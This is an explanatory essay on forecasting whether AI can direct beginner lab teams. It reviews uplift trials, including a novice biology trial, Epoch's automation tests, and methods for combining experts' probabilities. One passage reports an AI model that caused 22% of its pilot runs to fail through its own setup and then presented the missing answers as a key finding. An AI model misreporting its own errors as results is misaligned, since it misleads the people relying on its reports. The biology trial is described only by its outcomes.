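*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates directing AI research experiments from carrying them out. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. Another model, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. The Coder is the same in every run and is not told whether the Researcher is a model or a human, so differences in the results come mainly from the quality of the direction.

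Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with processor time as that baseline, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.15 to 4.37.

A forecaster who wants to extend the trend must first choose a measure. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of processor time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

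A laboratory version could use the same design, keeping the same assistants and changing the director each time. But the Coder is a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. A high score on TasteVal is therefore good evidence that a model can direct a skilled subordinate who reports accurately, but weaker evidence that it can direct three beginners who will not see a shoot for weeks.

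### A test for each part

The table gives one possible test for each part of directing the beginner team. The pass marks are only examples. A better way to set them is to give the same tests to plant scientists who have directed successful practice teams and put each mark near their scores.

| Part | Test | Pass mark | What the test misses | Nearest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The AI gets the equipment list, budget and dates, and writes an eight-week plan. It does this 20 times with different equipment. | Plant scientists judge 18 of 20 plans workable as written | Changing the plan when a delivery is late | Long-form tasks |
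| Clear instruction | A beginner carries out one step using only the AI's messages, while an observer watches. | 18 of 20 beginners do the step correctly | People who are tired, or confident enough to stop reading | The robot task in ABC-Bench |
| Diagnosing faults | The AI gets 50 cases from practice teams, each with a poor photograph and a two-line report, and may ask three questions per case. | The right fault in 40 of 50 | Whether a team would have sent the photograph | Short troubleshooting questions |
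| Conveying hands-on skill | The AI coaches a beginner for an hour by voice and image. The beginner then fills ten jars alone. | For 15 of 20 beginners, at least eight jars stay clean for two weeks | Bad habits that return in week four | None of those above |
| Coordinating people | Three volunteers with different timetables share 12 jobs, some of which depend on others. | 16 of 20 groups finish every job in the right order | Quarrels, and members who stop answering | None of those above |
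| Tracking progress | The AI receives a team's log in daily instalments for six weeks, then answers questions about it. | 45 of 50 right, with no invented entries | Events that nobody wrote down | TasteVal, over a few days |
| Recognising failure | The AI sees records of 20 doomed batches and 20 healthy ones, and advises the team to continue or restart. | It restarts at least 17 doomed batches and at most 3 healthy ones | Whether it would give up on a plan of its own | TasteVal, in part |

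Existing tests are most common for tasks a model can do alone on a computer. No existing test closely matches coaching someone through manual work or managing three people's schedules, because testing either one requires human volunteers.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured beginners' success at single tasks and at a sequence of them. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that screen for misuse. The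 other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Both groups had already received four hours of training in using language models.

Participants worked alone. They received goals but no methods, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

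Even careful organisers misjudged the pass marks. On the second day they added an easier mark for the warm-up because few people were passing. After the trial they cut the mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little of one material to reach it. They made that cut before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

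Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
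| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

No difference in the table is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still turn up about 6% of the time. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at it, compared with 63% of those without, which is significant at the usual 5% level. But the organisers made several comparisons and did not adjust for the number.

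Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, and the exception was the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary says 16 of 17 steps.) This count overstates the evidence that AI helped. Anyone who reaches step five has already passed steps one to four, so an early lead tends to show up at every later step. A statistical model of how far each person got avoids this problem. Under that model, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

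Another model, which pooled all five tasks, estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

### How much the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. The organisers assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. The actual rate without AI was about a third of the assumed rate, and experts had also forecast higher rates.

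With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The AI group's success rate was an estimated 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

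So the trial is good evidence against the gap of more than 20 percentage points that the organisers had planned for, but it cannot rule out a doubling from a low base. For a dangerous ability, a doubling could matter a great deal, because it could mean many more successes if many people try.

### Why good test scores did not carry over

The organisers had picked these models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, where the best models already beat experts. Part of the gap came from the models' own advice, which was usable for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct ones at a similar rate. A short question about the same procedure might not have exposed the wrong recommendations, because a question usually names the materials.

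The rest of the gap came from how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between week two and the last week, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while beginners often can't do either. When experts write the benchmark questions, the results don't show this difficulty.

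The 5.2% is a poor starting point for a forecast about 2029, because the models are more than a year old and the AI in the trial was used more to answer questions than to direct the work. It waited for participants to ask, and nobody had set it up to follow their progress over the eight weeks. An AI that started conversations and asked for photographs might have done much better with the same knowledge.

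### Three other comparisons

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. This is weak evidence that AI helped. If AI had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time.

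Everyone who failed could try again, and four of the five people with AI eventually succeeded. The paper reports that three of five succeeded in the other group, but it describes only two successes, one followed by another. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

The pilot's advice on design is more useful. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. The plant trial's organisers could do this by giving every practice team healthy jars at the start of week four. They would then learn how well the AI handles the later weeks, even with teams whose own jars had all gone mouldy in week two.

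The pilot also revealed faults that nobody would have listed in advance. In early sessions, an AI that used voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. People found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. Users of the later, text-only version complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Results are very different for computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, the novices with AI outscored experts who had the internet but no AI.

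The ratios of 4.16 for answers and 1.4 for laboratory tasks measure different things, so the exact gap between them means little. But both studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models are probably not the main explanation for the difference. Physical work seems to explain a large part of it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Some novices must have changed the models' right answers or never asked for them. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a person using a model will score at least as high as the model does alone. The novices knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online, but neither problem explains why the models scored higher alone.

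The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap between parts and wholes in work without beginners or a laboratory. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list examples). Staff graded the results against checklists of what they expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average, but staff would have rejected or revised the results of every task. The models also tended to miss the harder items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

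GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. An AI directing a beginner team in the plant trial might similarly attribute a problem to the leaves when its own instructions were wrong.

Results were similar in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

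But checklist scores can also rise high enough that the model completes the whole task. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. One would expect this to happen soonest with short, clearly defined tasks like this one.

### A model that passes every test

Suppose that a model passes all seven tests in the table by July 2029, and that in the autumn only 4 of its 20 teams succeed. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. A model whose teams succeed 60% of the time in the long run would do this badly about three times in 10,000. Something may be missing from the list of parts:

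- The model has to notice that there is a question. The diagnosis test hands it a photograph, but a real team may think everything is fine and send nothing for nine days.
- It has to choose what to leave out. If it sees nine faults in a beginner's technique and explains all nine, the beginner may fix the two easiest.
- It has to answer in time. Good advice that takes four minutes is no use to somebody holding an open jar.
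- The team has to believe it. People who have followed one bad instruction may ignore the next ten good ones, and somebody has to persuade them to throw away three weeks' work.
- It has to find its own mistakes. Each test starts with a clean record, but by week five the model is working with everything it got wrong in weeks one to four.
- It has to keep succeeding. A model that diagnoses 80% of faults correctly passes the test and still gets about eight wrong if a team sends it forty.
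- It has to hold the parts together. A sensible plan and a sensible timetable may both need the only clean workbench on Tuesday evening.

The list of parts may also be complete, and the tests may be at fault. The answers may have leaked into the model's training data, or the practice teams that supplied the photographs may have taken better ones than ordinary people do. Or the task may be too hard. To check that, the organisers could ask plant scientists to direct some teams through the same text, voice and image link. If those teams also fail, the problem is probably the eight-week limit, the equipment or the link, and better direction from the AI would not help much.

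If the scientists' teams do succeed, the organisers can have a human take over one part at a time from the AI. For example, a scientist could read the photographs while the AI does everything else. A large improvement would mean that the AI's diagnosis was weaker in practice than in the test. If no swap helps, the missing part is probably not on the list. Seven swaps with 20 teams each would take 420 volunteers, so the organisers would have to try the swaps on single weeks of the procedure, with fewer teams.

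A model might also fail the coaching test while its teams succeed, because they practised on spare leaves until they got it right. Failing one part makes success less likely only to the extent that the team has no substitute for it.

Experts should therefore answer two questions about the parts as well as the one about the whole. The first is how likely some model is to pass all seven tests by July 2029. The second is how likely at least 12 of the 20 teams in the trial are to succeed if the model directing them has passed all seven. An expert who answers 30% to the second question probably thinks the list of tests is missing something, and the organiser should ask what it is.

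## How probabilities for the parts combine

Suppose an expert gives each part of the ability a 70% chance. The chance that one AI will have all the parts could be as high as 70% or far lower, depending on how likely an AI with one part is to have the others.

### The chain rule

Let $A_1$ be the event that the AI chosen for the trial passes the first test, $A_2$ the event that it passes the second, and so on. For four tests, the joint probability, which is the probability that it passes them all, is

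$$P(A_1A_2A_3A_4) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1A_2)\,P(A_4 \mid A_1A_2A_3).$$

The vertical bar means "given". This formula is the chain rule, which holds for any events in any order. Every factor after the first is a conditional probability. For the last one, the expert has to estimate how likely the AI is to pass the fourth test, assuming it has passed the other three.

If passing some tests had no bearing on passing the others, the tests would be independent and the expert could multiply the four probabilities. AI abilities are rarely independent, because the same model takes every test, and more computing power, better training methods and more investment tend to improve many abilities together. If investment dries up, all the parts will probably arrive later. An AI that can spot mould in a bad photograph is therefore more likely than average to coach a beginner well, even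 though the two skills have little in common.

Safety engineers have the same problem with backup systems. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. An engineer who had multiplied five small probabilities of failure would have thought this practically impossible. A shared cause can likewise bring several successes at once in AI abilities.

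Some parts may compete for resources. A developer with a limited budget might improve a model's voice instead of its memory. But over several years the shared causes probably matter more.

### A worked example

An expert might give the AI a 70% chance of passing the test for each of four of the parts by July 2029: clear instruction, diagnosing faults, conveying hands-on skill and recognising failure.

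If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is $0.7^4 \approx 24\%$. If they are perfectly dependent, so that an AI that passes one passes them all, the chance is 70%. The expert's four answers are consistent with either figure.

To choose between them, the expert can think about why the tests might go together. Suppose there is a 60% chance of fast AI progress, in which case the AI has a 90% chance on each test, and a 40% chance of slow progress, in which case it has a 40% chance on each. Each test still has a 70% chance overall, because $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70$. The joint probability is

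$$0.6 \times 0.9^4 + 0.4 \times 0.4^4 = 0.394 + 0.010 \approx 0.40.$$

Nearly all of the chance that the AI passes all four comes from the fast scenario. In the slow scenario, that chance is less than 3%.

The chain rule gives the same answer, with factors of 70%, 79%, 84% and 87%. They rise because each pass is evidence of fast progress. The expert's probability of fast progress is 60% before any results, 77% after one pass and 94% after three.

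The assumption about dependence matters more when there are more parts. The table shows the results of the same three assumptions for four parts and for all seven.

| Assumption | All of four parts | All of seven parts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 8% |
| Fast or slow progress | 40% | 29% |
| Perfectly dependent | 70% | 70% |

The 40% may still be a little low, because it was calculated as if the tests were independent within each scenario. Two models trained during equally fast progress can differ in ability, and the better one will tend to do better on every test.

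The expert also needs the probability that the AI's teams succeed in the trial, which the test results alone do not settle. Suppose the expert gives the trial a 60% chance if the AI has passed all four tests and 10% if it has failed any. Then

$$0.40 \times 0.6 + 0.60 \times 0.1 = 0.30.$$

The same calculation would have given 22% if the tests were independent and 45% if they were perfectly dependent. Assuming perfect dependence instead of independence therefore roughly doubles the forecast, even though the expert's estimate for each test stays the same.

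### Evidence that splitting a question helps

Splitting the question lets an organiser see where experts disagree. Two experts may both give the whole ability 30%, one because the parts look difficult and the other because the parts look easy but not enough for the whole ability. Test results would affect their forecasts differently. Splitting the question also makes early results easier to use. In the worked example, the expert's forecast for the trial should rise from 30% to 39% if the AI passes its first test and fall to 10% if it fails.

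Splitting a question into parts can also reduce random error, such as when someone answers 60% on Monday and 70% on Thursday with no new information. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for the random error in an estimate combined from parts and compared it with the error in a direct answer.

The final step of the worked example shows where a gain can come from. Let $b$ be the probability that the AI passes all the tests, $a_1$ the probability of success in the trial if it does, and $a_0$ the probability if it does not. If each answer has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the typical size of the error), the variance of the combined answer is approximately

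$$\left[b^2 + (1-b)^2 + (a_1-a_0)^2\right]\sigma^2.$$

With $b = 0.4$, $a_1 = 0.6$, $a_0 = 0.1$ and random errors of 10 percentage points in each, the combined answer has an error of about 9 points, compared with 10 for a direct answer with the same random error. The gain is largest when $b$ is near one half and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are close together, where the error falls to about 7 points. But if the expert finds the three smaller questions harder and makes errors of 15 points on each, the combined answer is worse than the direct one. Errors that are all in the same direction also do not cancel.

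Conditioned assessment means choosing a related event, estimating the probability of the main event with and without it, and combining the answers mathematically, as in the fast and slow scenarios. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and in this way. The combined answers were more consistent than the direct ones when the students repeated the questionnaire, and more accurate under a quadratic scoring rule (the Brier score is one such rule). Combining seems to have reduced random error and made the answers less extreme. The benefit may not carry over from general knowledge to questions about AI in 2029.

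Results for quantities are more mixed. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate figures such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the total directly, while others estimated components, which the researchers multiplied. For car accidents, the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, and the estimates built from components by a factor of 1.9.

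Decomposition helped on five of the six problems with very large answers. The median error fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8, roughly a threefold gain. MacGregor and Armstrong call the typical gain approximately 20-fold because they subtracted one error factor from the other. On three of the four problems with smaller answers, decomposition increased the error. Direct guesses of annual immigration from Argentina were wrong by a factor of 5, and decomposed guesses by a factor of 47. People disagreed about each component as much as about the total, so there was little to gain from splitting it.

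Errors in the same direction also compound. If the probabilities for two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, since $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$. An expert who is too optimistic about AI in general will probably be too optimistic about every part of directing a team.

MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition only when people can estimate the components more accurately or more confidently than the whole. By that standard, a test of 50 photographs is a good component, because an expert can look at how current models do on similar images. The review also suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results.

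None of this settles whether to multiply probabilities when forecasting AI. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* notes that most research on splitting questions concerns quantities and trends over time, and quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that found few comparisons with control groups. The post proposes a short test in which four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question.

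### How a list changes the answer

An expert's probability for an event can depend on how the question describes it. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by supposing that people judge descriptions of events, and weigh the evidence that each description brings to mind. If $s(H)$ is the support that someone sees for a hypothesis $H$, and $s(A)$ the support for the alternative $A$, the judged probability of $H$ is

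$$\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)}.$$

"Unpacking" a description means listing some of the cases it covers. For example, when people are asked how likely it is that a death was a homicide rather than an accident, they give a higher probability if the question mentions homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger. The event is the same, but the longer description brings more cases to mind. Unpacking the alternative, in this case accidents, lowers the probability people give to homicide.

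Support theory is about the different ways one event could happen, whereas an ability needs all its parts together. The theory still matters here because a list of parts is also a list of ways to fail. An expert who has just read about missed mould, confusing instructions and a batch that should have been thrown away may give the whole ability a lower probability than one who has read only the main question. Reading a list of ways the team could recover might raise their estimate.

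But unpacking does not always raise a probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old who loved stuffed animals hated some kinds of pet. The average answer across the questions was 56% when no example was given, 57% when the question named a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 45% when it named an unlikely one, such as horses. An organiser who unpacks failure into unlikely causes might therefore make failure seem less likely.

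Different answers to two wordings of a question show that people are inconsistent, but not which answer is better. Redelmeier and Koehler, who studied doctors' judgements, attribute the effect to both memory and attention. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, which should help a forecaster, but it can also make the possibilities it names seem more important than they are. Asking half the experts the main question before they see the list, and the other half after, would at least show how much the list changes their answers.

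### Branches that nobody drew

A list can also mislead by leaving things out. The best-known demonstration is a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which Slovic and colleagues describe in their 1980 chapter. The study used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

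One group saw a tree of reasons a car might not start, without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Those causes then belonged under "other". Judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree, the share for "other" should have grown from 8% to 47%, but it grew to only 14%. People moved most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people with a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

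Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were not much better. Their "other" branch should have held 44% of failures and held about 22%.

An expert who looks at a table of tests may similarly think too little about what it leaves out, and so set the 60% chance of success after passing every test too high. If the right figure were 30%, the forecast for the whole ability would fall from 30% to 18%.

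Part of the effect may come from how people sort causes. Someone who sees no branch for mischief could reasonably count stolen petrol as a fuel problem. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this ambiguity and two other explanations. They found that ambiguity can add to the problem, but that people's reliance on causes that come easily to mind is the broader threat.

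Adding a line for "anything else" does not fully solve the problem, since the car diagrams had one. Before asking for the probability, organisers can ask experts to write down several ways an AI that passes all the tests could still fail. They can also collect lists from experts who have not seen the table. A plant scientist may think of something that no AI researcher would, such as a beginner opening the jars every day to check the leaves.

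### The multiple-stage fallacy

Missing branches tend to make a forecast of success too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, describes an error that makes it too low, the "multiple-stage fallacy". The forecaster lists many stages on the way to an event, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the event is very unlikely.

His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% for all six. After Trump passed the first four, the same numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

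Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such forecasts. People multiply ordinary probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. They ignore other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages can drive any forecast towards zero. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of passing each of seven tests, given that it has passed the ones before. Its chance of passing all seven is about 70%, but an expert who cautiously estimates 85% for each test would put it at about 32%.

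Yudkowsky argues that asking for conditional probabilities only partly solves the problem, because people do not update enough on events they only imagine. Forecasters revise their view of a candidate far more when he has actually won four contests than when they are asked to suppose he wins them. In the worked example, three passes should raise the chance of the fourth from 70% to 87%, so an expert who raises it only to 75% has updated too little.

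Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all. Another of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman objected that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

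Kaufman's argument about the method itself is stronger. The chain rule is a theorem, and the three mistakes Yudkowsky describes are all in the numbers people put into it. One surprising nomination is also weak evidence against it, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky is right to warn about long lists, because with seven parts, seven small errors of caution are multiplied together, and anyone who wants a low answer can always think of an eighth part.

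The worked example avoids some of this. Its scenario makes high probabilities natural, and its 10% chance of success with a part missing allows for other routes. It still depends on the expert being willing to say 90% when 90% is right.

### Why the whole can arrive later than every part

Surveys often ask for the year in which each ability will arrive. Taking the latest of those years as the forecast for the whole usually gives a date that is too early.

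Let $T_1, \dots, T_4$ be the dates on which AI first has each of four necessary parts. The whole ability cannot arrive before the last of them, so its date $T$ satisfies

$$T \geq \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4).$$

The whole ability may arrive later than the last of its parts, because the parts may first appear in different models, and even a model that has them all may be unable to use them together. If a part turns out to be unnecessary, the whole ability can arrive before that part does.

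The latest date falls before some year $t$ only if all four parts arrive before $t$, and

$$P(\max(T_1,\dots,T_4) \leq t) = P(T_1 \leq t, \dots, T_4 \leq t) \leq \min_i P(T_i \leq t).$$

So the probability that all four parts have arrived is never higher than the probability that the least likely one has. It is usually lower, because any of them might be late. The table extends the worked example to other years, keeping the 60% chance of fast progress.

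| By July of | Each part, if progress is fast | Each part, if progress is slow | Each part, overall | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| 2028 | 75% | 20% | 53% | 19% |
| 2029 | 90% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 2030 | 95% | 55% | 79% | 53% |

Each part's probability passes 50% by July 2028, but the probability of having all four does not pass 50% until about two years later. That later date is the median for the last part to arrive, although the expert expects no particular part to be late. If the parts were independent, the gap would be longer, because each part would have to reach 84% for all four together to reach 50%. The gap would disappear only if all the parts arrived at the same time.

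### Asking for both and comparing

Direct answers and decomposed answers go wrong in different ways, so it makes sense to collect both from each expert and compare them.

1. The organiser asks for the probability of the whole ability, along with a short reason. A random half of the experts answer this before they see any list of parts, and the rest answer it afterwards.
2. The expert gives a probability for one part, then for a second part assuming the AI has the first, and so on. To make the assumption vivid, the expert writes a sentence or two about what must have happened in AI for it to be true.
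3. The expert lists ways in which an AI with all the parts could still fail and ways in which an AI without one of them could succeed, then gives the probability of the whole ability in each case.
4. The organiser calculates the probability that the answers about the parts imply and shows it to the expert beside the direct answer.
5. The expert may revise any of the answers, including the direct one, and explains the change. The organiser keeps the original answers as well as the revised ones.

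Suppose the expert in the worked example gave a direct answer of 50%, but the answers about the parts imply 30%. Raising the chance of success with all four parts from 60% to 100% would bring the total only to 46%, so the expert has to change something else. The parts may be more likely than the expert first said, or less necessary. With the other answers unchanged, a total of 50% would need a 43% chance of success with a part missing, and an expert who believes that should probably take a part off the list.

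A direct answer of 10% would point to the opposite problem. It would be consistent only if the chance of success with all four parts were also 10%, the same as with a part missing. The expert would be treating the four tests as no help in predicting the trial.

An ability cannot be more likely than a part it strictly requires. If an expert says that a part is strictly necessary and gives it a 40% chance, but gives the whole ability 60%, the answers are logically inconsistent. The organiser should point this out but let the expert decide which answer to change.

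Experts can easily settle such differences too quickly. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated the same quantity by two methods generally chose a figure between their two estimates. An expert with answers of 50% and 30% may likewise offer 40% without deciding what was wrong with either. The organiser should ask which of the underlying answers has changed, and accept 50% or 30% if the expert can defend it.

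## Asking about dates and probabilities years ahead

The full question about the beginner team covers a single trial in late 2029. Anyone planning safeguards will also want to know how the chances change after that. The organisers could repeat the trial every second autumn until 2039 and ask experts about the first trial in which at least 12 of the 20 AI-directed teams succeed.

### One curve, two ways to ask

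Researchers can draw an expert's beliefs about when an event will happen as a curve showing, for each year, the probability that it will have happened by then. They can give the expert a year and ask for the probability (a fixed-year question), or give a probability and ask for the year when the curve reaches it (a fixed-probability question).

Epoch AI lists both kinds of answer for one model-based forecast of transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to remake the economy. The forecast gives a probability of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It also gives the year when the probability reaches each of three levels, which is 2031 for 10%, 2052 for 50% and after 2100 for 90%. These answers agree because they come from a single curve. People seldom have a complete curve in mind, so their answers to the two kinds of question may not agree.

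*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities. The format affected the answers to every question about dates, as it had in the pilot studies.

The same thing happened in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). A random half gave the probability of reaching each milestone by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away based on the first group's answers and 17 years away based on the second group's.

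In a 2019 survey by a different team, asking about fixed probabilities shortened the forecasts by 57% (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). In an analysis that also included the researchers' backgrounds, the question format was the only significant predictor of the dates they gave.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. Their published dates depend partly on that choice, and would be earlier if the fixed-probability format counted for more. It is also unclear why the formats give different answers. Cautious people may avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is nearly certain within 50 years may write 80%, which stretches the curve toward later dates.

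Asking about fixed years is more convenient for a developer with a deadline, because the answer is the probability that the safeguards will be needed by then, and it can be scored directly with the Brier score. The years should suit the decision. A list of 10, 20 and 50 years is little use to someone who has to act by 2029, and may suggest that nothing much will happen sooner. Giving a random half of the experts the other format takes almost no extra work and shows how much the answers depend on the format.

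### All tasks and all occupations

Changing the description of the event made an even bigger difference. In 2023, one group of researchers forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group forecast when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. Forecasts made in 2016 put the two events 45 and 122 years away.

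These dates are too old to use as current forecasts, but the gap between them is still informative. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or very nearly able, to do every job. Under both definitions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but the two questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs such as surgery first may well have led them to give later dates. In a preprint of the same paper,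 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought of occupations as including physical work, or may have forecast adoption despite being told not to.

The survey also produced a third date, based on researchers' estimates of how much of the progress towards human level in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that rate of progress into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. Any one of these figures, quoted alone as "what AI researchers expect", mostly reflects which question was chosen.

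For the beginner team, the organisers should ask everyone the same preceding questions or vary them at random. Before the survey goes out, they could also ask a few experts to explain aloud what they are imagining, since an instruction in the definition may not be enough.

### Several dates, and "never"

A single date shows little about an expert's uncertainty. Two experts may both give 2033 as their median, even if one thinks the event will almost certainly happen between 2031 and 2035 and the other thinks it could happen next year or in 2060. An organiser can tell these views apart by asking for quantiles, such as the years by which the event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having happened. If an expert is well calibrated, about half of the events they forecast this way should happen between the first and last of those years.

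Quantiles can also describe an amount on a fixed date, as in the monthly panel's question about working hours assisted by AI. Experts can easily confuse the two uses, because a low quantile for an amount means slow progress while a low quantile for a date means fast progress. Spelling out the question in words helps, for example, "Give a year early enough that you see only a one-in-four chance of success by then."

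Asking for several dates also reveals mistakes. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues dropped 12 respondents whose probabilities did not rise over time, as they must when each later period includes the earlier one. Using several dates makes scoring fairer too. Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance of success by the end of 2031, and the first successful trial finishes two weeks late. The expert looks badly wrong if scored on that date alone, but answers for 2029, 2031 and 2033 would show that the forecast was nearly right.

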